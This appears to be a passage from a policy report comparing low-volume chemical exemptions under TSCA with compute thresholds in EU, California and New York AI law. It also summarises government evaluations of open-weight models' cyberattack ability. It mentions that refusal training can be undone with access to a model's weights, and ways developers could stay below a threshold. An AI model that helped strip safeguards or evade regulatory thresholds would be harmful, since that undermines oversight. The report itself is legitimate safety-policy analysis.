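Early in 2026, both committees released drafts that would amend TSCA and renew EPA's authority to charge fees. The House draft would revise many parts of the law, while the Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals, according to Wiley Rein's comparison, *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026).

The draft by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) would set new milestones for EPA's review of full notices. EPA would have to assign staff within 10 days and meet the company within 30. If it missed the deadline for a decision, it would have to explain why in writing, but the chemical would not be approved automatically. The draft's section on new chemicals has no tiers of review and no role for outside assessors.

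These milestones would do little for low-volume applicants, since they apply to notices under section 5(a)(1), while the exemption falls under section 5(h)(4). A meeting on day 30 would also come too late for a review that should end that day. The draft would leave the exemption's legal test unchanged but would require EPA to invite applications for new exemptions every year. Trade groups could use this to propose exemptions for whole categories, as they did in 1981.

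The draft would also exempt chemicals that a regulator in another OECD country has approved for the same uses. EPA would presume that such a chemical poses no unreasonable risk unless there was evidence against it. The exemption would be of limited use for European chemicals because nobody approves substances sold in the EU below 1 tonne a year. Above that amount, ECHA checks only that a registration is complete, so it is unclear whether a registration would count as an approval.

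The draft would make it harder for EPA to restrict chemicals submitted through full notices (PMNs), because EPA would have to find that a risk was "more likely than not" to occur. Even for small volumes, companies might then prefer a PMN, which would have an easier test than an exemption and no 10,000 kg limit.

### What the Senate draft would change

The Senate draft has more provisions aimed at small volumes. The committee's one-page *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”* describes four tiers of review, which would separate familiar chemicals from new and unusual ones. Chemicals for semiconductors would get a streamlined review if they met strict safety requirements. Curtis also mentioned authorizations for low volume and low exposure. The draft has only placeholders for the length of each review.

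It would apparently also relax the legal test for exemptions. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) reports that the test would change from "will not present" an unreasonable risk to "is not likely to present" one. That would bring it close to the current test for an unrestricted PMN.

Under a new "stewardship pathway", a company would assess its own chemical using EPA's methods and commit to particular uses. The chemical would stay off the Inventory, and the commitments would bind everyone in the supply chain. The low-volume exemption already works similarly, except that EPA does the assessment and the company can make at most 10,000 kg a year. The summary mentions no volume limit for the new pathway.

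Companies could also pay an outside assessor accredited by EPA to review their risk assessments in return for a faster decision. Freedhoff warned that a consulting firm might prepare one company's submission and also serve as an assessor, and so in effect review its own work. EPA would have 18 months to set up the program, and she expected it to take staff away from reviewing chemicals.

The two sides agree that the draft contains at least one form of default approval, in which a chemical could enter the market because EPA had run out of time, but they disagree about when. Earthjustice's *Senate TSCA Bill Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that it could happen in several circumstances, including after an outside assessor had reviewed the company's work. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) finds such a route only in the stewardship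 pathway. Both organizations have a stake in the outcome, since Earthjustice campaigns against looser rules and Bergeson & Campbell represents companies that file notices.

Default approval would give EPA a strong reason to decide on time but, as Senator Sheldon Whitehouse pointed out, it would also reward a company for withholding information until the deadline passed. It would not guarantee fast decisions either. Most of EPA's backlog of low-volume notices built up before January 2025, while companies could still start production if EPA took no action within 30 days. Many applicants had presumably agreed to suspend their reviews because EPA could otherwise have refused the exemption.

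### What became of the drafts and the fees

Neither draft won much support from Democrats. Borst (2026) reported in *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering* that members of the Senate committee largely agreed that its draft still needed work. Bergeson & Campbell noted, however, that both parties wanted EPA to have enough resources, train companies in its methods and standardize reviews of similar chemicals.

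Congress then put off the larger changes as the midterm elections approached. On September 2, President Trump signed a temporary spending law that extended EPA's authority to charge fees from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). The law did not change how EPA reviews new chemicals.

In November, Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might renew the fees before then but was unlikely to make more substantive changes to TSCA. If it does not renew them by December 11, EPA will lose funding that, according to Whitehouse, pays for a quarter of its new-chemicals program.

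## 2023 to 2026: compute thresholds in AI law and the duties below them

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York also set a quantity at which a company's fuller duties begin. That quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

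### How to estimate training compute

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developer trains it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computers adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives a simple estimate:

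training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this comes to 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Threshold | Where it applies | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, as a sign that a model is general-purpose | 63 times the threshold |
| 10^25 | EU, for presumed "systemic risk" | 63 percent of it |
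| 10^26 | California and New York | 6.3 percent of it |

The developer could pass 10^25 by training the same model on 24 trillion tokens. To pass 10^26, it would need about four times as many parameters and four times as many tokens.

The formula works best for models that use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the estimate. The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which California and New York include in the total.

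A company can usually work out in advance how much compute it will use, just as it can work out how much of a chemical it will make. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers are expected under the EU's AI law to know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve the computers ahead of time.

### The US executive order of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the models from theft and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies did not have to report models below these thresholds.

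President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its replacement, signed three days later, set no compute threshold. In December 2025 he signed another order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the thresholds in California and New York stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

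### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave in tests, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

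The example model is below 10^25, so its developer normally owes none of this. It still has the four duties of every general-purpose developer, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* lists in its copy of the July 2026 text:

- keep technical documentation of the model, and give it to the authorities if they ask
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
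- publish a summary of the content used for training

A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source license and publishes the parameters is exempt from the first two duties. None of the four requires the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities or to report an incident.

These duties depend on whether a model is general-purpose, which the Act defines without a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore added a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with their draft and shows that the Commission raised the figure from 10^22 before it applied.

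When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The lower tier therefore covers many more companies than the few leading ones.

The figure is only a guide, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A model above it is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and a model below it may be general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well. A smaller version of a general-purpose model also counts, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute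 (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

### Rules on uses, whatever the compute

A company that trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so it will usually have no duties under the AI Act for the model itself. But the Act also has rules for particular uses of AI, and these have no compute threshold, just as an EU ban on a named chemical can apply to any quantity.

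- **Banned uses:** The first bans took effect in February 2025. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported in advance.
- **Transparency:** Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and companies that publish deepfakes have had to label them.
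- **High-risk uses:** If an employer uses the small model to sort job applications, both the employer and the supplier of the system will have further duties. These begin on December 2, 2027, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The dates for high-risk uses come from the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026. They are later than the dates in the original Act, which the EU postponed in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

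These rules apply to whoever supplies or uses the finished system, which may not be the company that trained the model. They also work best when lawmakers have identified a dangerous use in advance. If the small model were good at something lawmakers had not listed, such as finding flaws in banking software, the developer would have no duty to look for that ability or tell anyone about it.

### How the EU enforces the rules

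The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict access to a model and fine the developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

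On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. This suggests that some other recipients had only models below 10^25, and that the Commission is already using its power to request information about such models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new powers.

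### How the Commission can reach below 10^25

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk regardless of its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The developer then has the same duties as if the model had crossed the threshold.

The Commission can designate a model only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. An annex to the Act lists the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many business and individual users it has.

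The number of users is the criterion closest to exposure in chemical law. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A small model trained with little compute could therefore be a candidate if many companies use it.

A developer with new reasons can ask the European Commission to reconsider a model's systemic-risk designation after six months, and again six months after a refusal. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

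The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. The power is still new in practice, since enforcement began only in August. The scientific panel held its second regular meeting on November 23 (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Designation also depends on someone noticing that a model is unusually capable, but its developer has no duty to run the tests that would show it.

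Under Article 51, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A model below that threshold that clearly has such capabilities would therefore also meet the legal definition, even without a decision by the Commission. But developers have little reason to volunteer for the heavier duties, so the Commission's power to designate models is probably more useful.

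The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission has no such power over the 1-tonne threshold in REACH. It had not used its power over the AI threshold by July 2026, when the text still gave 10^25, and does not appear to have done so since. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the figure either.

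### California: nothing below 10^26

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

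A developer that has trained only the 70-billion-parameter model has no duties under SB 53. It is in a similar position to a company selling 900 kg a year of a new chemical in the EU.

The law has two provisions that cover smaller models if their developer has also trained, or started training, a frontier model. It "encourages" but does not require the developer to report serious safety incidents involving its smaller models. It also protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they warn of a catastrophic risk from any of the developer's broadly capable models, including those below the 10^26 threshold.

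Another California law, which SB 53 mentions in its summary of existing rules, applies at any level of compute. It requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system that is available to Californians and that they have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. This documentation may help people learn what a model was trained on, but it does not describe the model's capabilities.

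The legislature said it left out smaller models to avoid burdening smaller companies that were behind the frontier. But it acknowledged that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law. Its argument, like the EU's for the 1-tonne threshold, was about priorities.

### The lighter tier for developers with less revenue

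Above 10^26 operations, a developer's duties under SB 53 also depend on its revenue. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases one, with details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

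Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. They must give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

Only these larger developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under it.

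SB 53's revenue test makes the law more affordable for small companies, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and few customers could train the same model as an established company and have much lighter duties. Unlike REACH, SB 53 counts affiliated companies together, which makes it harder to stay under the revenue threshold by setting up a subsidiary.

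### New York: the same threshold from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the act close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

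New York's original act covered models below 10^26 FLOP if a developer had trained them using a frontier model or its output, a method called distillation, and the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no such clause. A company could now distill a frontier model into one trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, like the example model, and have no duties under the New York act for the smaller model. In the EU, it would have at least the four duties for general-purpose models.

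The amended law uses California's compute and revenue thresholds, and its duties are similar, with a few differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Developers above $500 million in revenue file a statement at least every two years and share the program's costs |
| Maximum penalty, for those developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
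| Models at or below 10^26 | Voluntary incident reports by frontier developers | No duties |

New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, regardless of compute.

### Who can change the state thresholds

Neither state lets officials designate a model below 10^26. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the figure. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check.

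In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend changes each year from 2028. It can also write rules, including further reporting requirements, but the act applies only to frontier models, so its rules probably can't cover smaller ones. Both states still had the 10^26 threshold in early December 2026.

### Lighter duties or no filing

In the AI laws, the closest equivalent to the shorter US review of low-volume chemicals is a lighter set of duties. The match is inexact because none of the three laws makes a company wait for approval before releasing a model, even above the highest threshold.

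| Law | Model | What the developer owes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose, up to 10^25 FLOP and not classified as a systemic risk | Technical documentation on request, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Lighter duties |
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose, as is usual below 10^23 | Nothing for the model itself, though rules on particular uses apply | No filing |
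| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | A short public report and incident reports | Lighter duties |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 or below | Nothing, though a separate law requires public documentation of training data for generative AI | No filing |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | A short public report and incident reports | Lighter duties |
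| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 or below | Nothing | No filing |

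## How far the chemical record applies to AI models below a threshold

The chemical record gives some reason to worry about lighter duties for AI models below a threshold, since about 600 PFAS got through the US low-volume exemption and EPA has apparently never revoked one of those permissions. But AI models differ from chemicals in several ways, some of which make a lighter tier safer for AI and others riskier.

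### Comparisons with chemical law

A few writers have compared chemical regulation with AI regulation. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), uses REACH for what its author calls a thought experiment. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH's register of substances above 1 tonne a year as a precedent for a government register of AI models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses REACH's definitions of research to help interpret what counts as research under the EU's AI Act. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) draws on TSCA's exemption for test marketing, under which a company must tell EPA the largest amount it will make and the largest number of people it will expose.

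The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* is the only one of these about PFAS. It argues that some harms from AI will build up slowly and out of sight, and that companies will hold much of the evidence.

These comparisons rely on other parts of chemical law and don't draw on the record of the low-volume exemption. An argument from that record to AI would have five steps:

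1. A law uses quantity as a stand-in for danger.
2. The stand-in fails for a class of products that regulators could recognize.
3. Those products get a light review, which misses the danger.
4. Once a product is in use, regulators find it hard to withdraw permission.
5. Lawmakers should therefore add other safeguards for products below the threshold.

The record on PFAS supports the first four steps fairly well, although nobody has shown that an exempted PFAS made anyone ill. Applying the argument to AI requires separate evidence for each step.

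### Kilograms measure exposure, and compute measures capability

Chemical regulators use kilograms to estimate exposure. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is closer to hazard than to exposure, and it doesn't indicate how many people will use the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for choosing general-purpose models for scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, though an easy one to measure.

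Compute is in one respect a better stand-in for hazard than production volume, because a model trained with a hundredth of its contemporaries' compute is usually less capable than they are, while a chemical's toxicity does not depend on how much of it a company makes.

Unlike a chemical's toxicity, the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. The US limit of 10,000 kg a year allows the same amount of a given substance today as it did in 1995. A limit of 10^25 FLOP allows more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* explains that because compute costs money, developers would try to use less of it even if no law existed.

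### How capable are models below the lines?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes enough about its models for outsiders to estimate their training compute. It also releases them as "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table applies the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) to the figures in DeepSeek-AI's reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

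| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 (EU) | Share of 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% | 4.3% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 9.7% |

The formula leaves out later training, so V4-Pro's actual compute may be above the EU threshold. V4-Flash would reach that threshold only if later training used three times as much compute as the initial training. All three models are far below the threshold in California and New York.

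DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by about 3 to 6 months on reasoning. V4-Flash, when allowed to reason for longer, does about as well on reasoning as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, though it knows fewer facts and does worse on the hardest agent tasks. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 15 times the figure for V4-Flash. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover GPT-4o but not V4-Flash, which reasons far better.

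The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released five months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't at the frontier even then. The simulated network had no active defenders.

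Other comparisons of open-weight and closed models find similar gaps. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity. In May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general capability. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed US models. These results are weaker evidence about the thresholds, because an open-weight model can still be above 10^25. For example, Epoch AI's list gives a rough estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 for an earlier GLM model.

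The compute needed for a given level of ability is still falling. By DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, is about as good as that of V4-Pro, which came out roughly five months earlier and took more than twice the compute. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in about 14 months. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but even a short trend at this rate would make a fixed threshold miss many capable models.

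### Distillation and thinking time

Developers can also get more ability from a small model by distilling a larger one. The law firm Fenwick explained in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the smaller model loses only a little performance and might fall below the EU threshold. A company could keep the large model to itself and sell only the small one, since the AI Act regulates what companies place on the market. The large model may still be covered, however, because the act can also be read to include systems that a company supplies for its own use, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues.

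Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so V4-Pro needs about 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens, the limit for each attempt at AISI's simulated attack. That is about a millionth of its training compute. Even if the law counted this computation, a user could add a lot of it without coming near any legal threshold.

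### Is there an AI equivalent of PFAS?

EPA can recognize a PFAS from its molecular structure, before anyone tests it. The closest equivalent in AI is a biological model, because its developer knows from the start that it will be trained on DNA or protein sequences. Training a small one, with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of sequence data, would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the special threshold of 10^23 for biological models in President Biden's executive order. The model probably would not count as general-purpose in the EU, so the EU's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to it, however much compute it used.

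Regulators could recognize distilled models as a class in the same way, by asking how the developer trained them. Skill at cyberattacks, one of the most worrying abilities, is harder to spot in advance. It tends to come with skill at programming, which nearly every developer wants, and someone has to test the model to find out how skilled it is.

All this evidence concerns what models can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases at about $1,000 each. That was research, and nobody has tied a catastrophe to a model below 10^25 FLOP. The PFAS record has the same gap between hazards people have good reason to suspect and harms they have traced.

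### The case for a compute threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds know that compute is a crude measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) sets out their case most fully. It focuses on dangers that no model poses yet but the next generation might, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. It argues that these dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators should have developers test every model above a compute threshold and impose restrictions only if the tests find danger. If a generation of models proves harmless, regulators can raise the threshold.

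Compute has practical advantages as a basis for a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training ends, while the number of users becomes clear only after release, when it may be too late. Cloud companies already measure compute to bill customers, and the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares checking it to measuring carbon emissions at a smokestack. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the tests. Testing every new model would burden start-ups and find little. The European Commission made a similar argument when it reduced the tests for chemicals at 1–10 tonnes.

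If the purpose of a compute threshold is to find new dangers, a sub-threshold model that matches last year's best doesn't count against it, because developers should already have tested the larger models that first had those abilities. Transformer explicitly sets aside the question of what to do once dangerous abilities spread to smaller models, and the PFAS record bears on that question. One can fully accept the case for a threshold as a way to find new dangers and still want some duties for models below it.

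Critics have two better complaints, the first of which is that nobody checks the compute figures companies report. Compute could be as verifiable as smokestack emissions, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on companies' reports and have no independent technical way to confirm them. Outsiders can't do much better. Epoch AI estimated the compute of the closed model Gemini 1.5 Pro partly from its test scores, which defeats the purpose of using compute as a proxy for capability.

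The other complaint is that a fixed threshold becomes both too high and too low over time, as small models become more capable and ordinary ones grow past it. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the 200 will be well behind the frontier by then, but their developers will still have to meet the full requirements unless lawmakers raise the threshold. Raising it would exempt more models that are as capable as today's best.

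### Regulating developers or capabilities instead

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, regardless of the size of each model. This fits how developers work, because most of their research computing goes into experiments and other work that a single model's compute count leaves out, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows. A rule for large developers would also cover a small model distilled from a large one, if the same company made both.

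The weakness of this approach is that a small company could also make a dangerous model. A start-up could train an open-weight model further on attack software and still be far below any threshold for large developers. The proposal is not meant to be the only form of AI regulation, and it excludes narrow systems that perform specific tasks.

Lawmakers could also set the threshold by capability, which is what they care about. The usual objection is the cost of testing, part of which has fallen sharply. At the prices AISI gives, one attempt at its simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the ten attempts AISI made per model come to between $12 and $850. The staff who design the tests and interpret the results presumably cost far more, but they can reuse a test on the next model. A government institute could therefore screen many small models at no cost to start-ups,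 at least for cyberattacks. Tests for biological risks may be much harder to automate.

These approaches work best together. A compute threshold can identify the developers who must run extensive tests of their own, and a government institute can run a cheap screen for surprises in models below it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. A law that used both approaches would be more robust because it would depend less on choosing the right number.

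### What a quick review could find

AI law has no review below the thresholds. If lawmakers added a short one, it might miss dangerous models, as the 30-day review seems to have missed some PFAS.

A short review of AI models below a threshold would have a better chance of catching harmful ones than EPA's review of low-volume chemicals. EPA could not have obtained the missing toxicity studies of PFAS in 30 days or even 90, but AI testers can produce new data within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and AISI published its test results before the end of July. There are also fewer models to check than chemicals. EPA has received roughly 290 low-volume notices a year since 2016. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified between 200 and 330 models above 10^23 FLOP in total, although it now warns that counts this far below the frontier could miss most published models.

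A quick test still detects only the abilities that testers look for. AISI warns that its results apply only to cybersecurity, and that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not try to elicit their best performance.

Test results for a model also go out of date. A finding that a chemical damages the liver at a certain dose will still be true in thirty years, but small changes can alter how safe a model is, which the essay on forever chemicals acknowledges as a limit of its own analogy. According to AISI, someone with access to a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. This should take much less than a third of the original compute, the point at which EU duties begin for a company that modifies another's model, so the person who makes the model more dangerous would usually have no duties as its developer.

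### Closed models can be withdrawn, but released weights cannot

A closed model, which people use through the developer's own servers, is much easier to withdraw than a chemical. The developer can switch it off the same day, whereas stocks of a withdrawn chemical may remain in warehouses.

Open weights are more like PFAS in a river. AISI notes that once a developer releases the weights, it permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban a user. In some ways the model is harder to contain than the chemical. PFAS become more dilute as they spread, and a factory has to keep making them to keep polluting, whereas a developer has to release a model only once for others to make copies that work as well as the original.

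However, the danger from an old model can shrink even if nobody removes the model. Software companies fix the flaws it can find, and defenders get access to stronger models. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It measured that gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. This reasoning works for cyberattacks but less well for biological weapons, because the human immune system can't be patched like software.

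EU law is most lenient toward openly licensed models, which are the hardest to withdraw. Below the systemic-risk tier, it exempts them from two of the four duties for general-purpose models. There are good reasons to favor open models, since companies can run them privately and researchers can study them in detail. But if the PFAS record supports extra safeguards for any models below the compute thresholds, the case is clearest for open-weight models with dangerous abilities.

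Chemical law offers five such safeguards, and each has a cost.

### Barring named classes

EPA no longer accepts low-volume notices for new PFAS, whatever the quantity. McKernon and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Their register would generally start at 10^26 FLOP, but at 10^23 for models in five areas:

- nuclear technology
- chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people
- biology
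- cyberattacks
- the ability to copy or improve themselves

A model would qualify if its developer trained it mainly on data about one of these areas, or if someone had shown that it makes dangerous work in that area easier.

A test of whether a model was trained "mainly" on biological data is easy to apply but also easy to get around. Suppose a developer trains a general model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion are DNA sequences. DNA makes up only about 7 percent of the data, so the model falls outside the test, even though its training included as much DNA as that of a specialist model trained on 1 trillion tokens of only DNA. Lawmakers could base the test on the number of biological tokens instead of their share.

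The main burden would fall on harmless models in the named classes. University laboratories train many biological models to design medicines or study evolution, and most of these models could not help anyone make a weapon. EPA accepted the same burden on harmless PFAS because it could not distinguish them from harmful ones in 30 days. For AI, the bar should probably lead to a test rather than the full duties, since a test might clear a harmless model within weeks.

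### No approval by silence

Since January 2025, companies have had to wait for EPA's answer before making a chemical under the low-volume exemption. An equivalent rule would be a much bigger change for AI than it was for chemicals, because even developers above the highest thresholds do not need approval to release a model. Carpenter and Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* that licensing based on drug regulation, if applied simplistically, would fit the risks of frontier AI poorly.

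Delay would be more damaging for AI models than it is for chemicals. A catalyst is still useful after waiting a year for EPA, but an open-weight model that starts out four months behind the frontier may have no users left after waiting another year. EPA's backlog shows how a nominal 30-day limit could turn into a much longer wait.

A waiting period would also be hard to enforce across borders. Customs officers can stop a drum of chemicals, but people in other countries can download model weights that a company has published in China. The best case for a waiting period would be a short hold on open-weight releases that had failed a quick screen, because published weights can't be recalled. Regulators can still ask the developer of a closed model to change it after release.

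### Binding conditions

The low-volume exemption makes a company's promises about volume, use and releases legally binding. *AI Behind Closed Doors* draws on the similar limits on test marketing to recommend that AI companies set rules for which staff may use their most advanced models internally, and for what purposes.

A developer of a closed model below the threshold could make comparable promises to a regulator. For example, it might promise to offer a model with strong hacking skills only to security firms whose identity it had checked, and to tell the regulator if it wanted to open access to everyone. The model could then reach the people who need it without going through a full assessment. But the developer would have to monitor its customers, which costs money and gives it access to information they may prefer to keep private.

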